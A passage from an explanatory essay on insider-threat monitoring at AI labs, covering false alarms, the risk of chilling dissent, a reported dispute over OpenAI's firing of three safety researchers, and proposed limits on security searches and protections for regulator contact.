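False alarms also do harm. In a lab with 2,000 staff, the 3,650 false alarms in the base-rate example amount to almost two per person per year. If the lab demanded an explanation for each one, nearly everybody would come under suspicion at some point. Staff who feel distrusted may also stop reporting lost keys and borrowed logins, which the lab needs to know about. To limit the harm, the software can show analysts a code in place of each name, and reveal the name only when a second person agrees that the alarm justifies it.

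Monitoring can also discourage dissent, because the tools used to catch thieves can identify employees who have criticised the company. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate security from disagreement. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

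The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

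Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing the evidence behind OpenAI's investigation. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, but an outside evaluator needs some of it to work. When a researcher sends a file to an evaluator, the log may look the same whether he is doing his job or breaking a rule. The lab should therefore agree in writing, before the work starts, who may send what to which evaluator and through which channel. A researcher who follows the agreement can then use it to defend himself, and an investigator has a clear rule to apply.

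The lab also needs limits on its own searches. Before security staff search a named person's records, they should state a security reason and get approval from somebody outside their own department and that person's management chain. They shouldn't be able to search for contacts with regulators, board members, lawyers or the company's own line for reporting concerns. A separate system should record every search, and a board member should review a sample. These rules would matter to people like the OpenAI employees who warned their leaders about lax security, since an embarrassed executive might want to know who else agreed with them.

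A dishonest insider could try to abuse such protection by claiming that a transfer was a report to a regulator. The protection should therefore cover contact with the regulator, not the amount of data sent. The limit on outgoing data can apply to everyone, because reporting a concern doesn't require sending two terabytes of weights.
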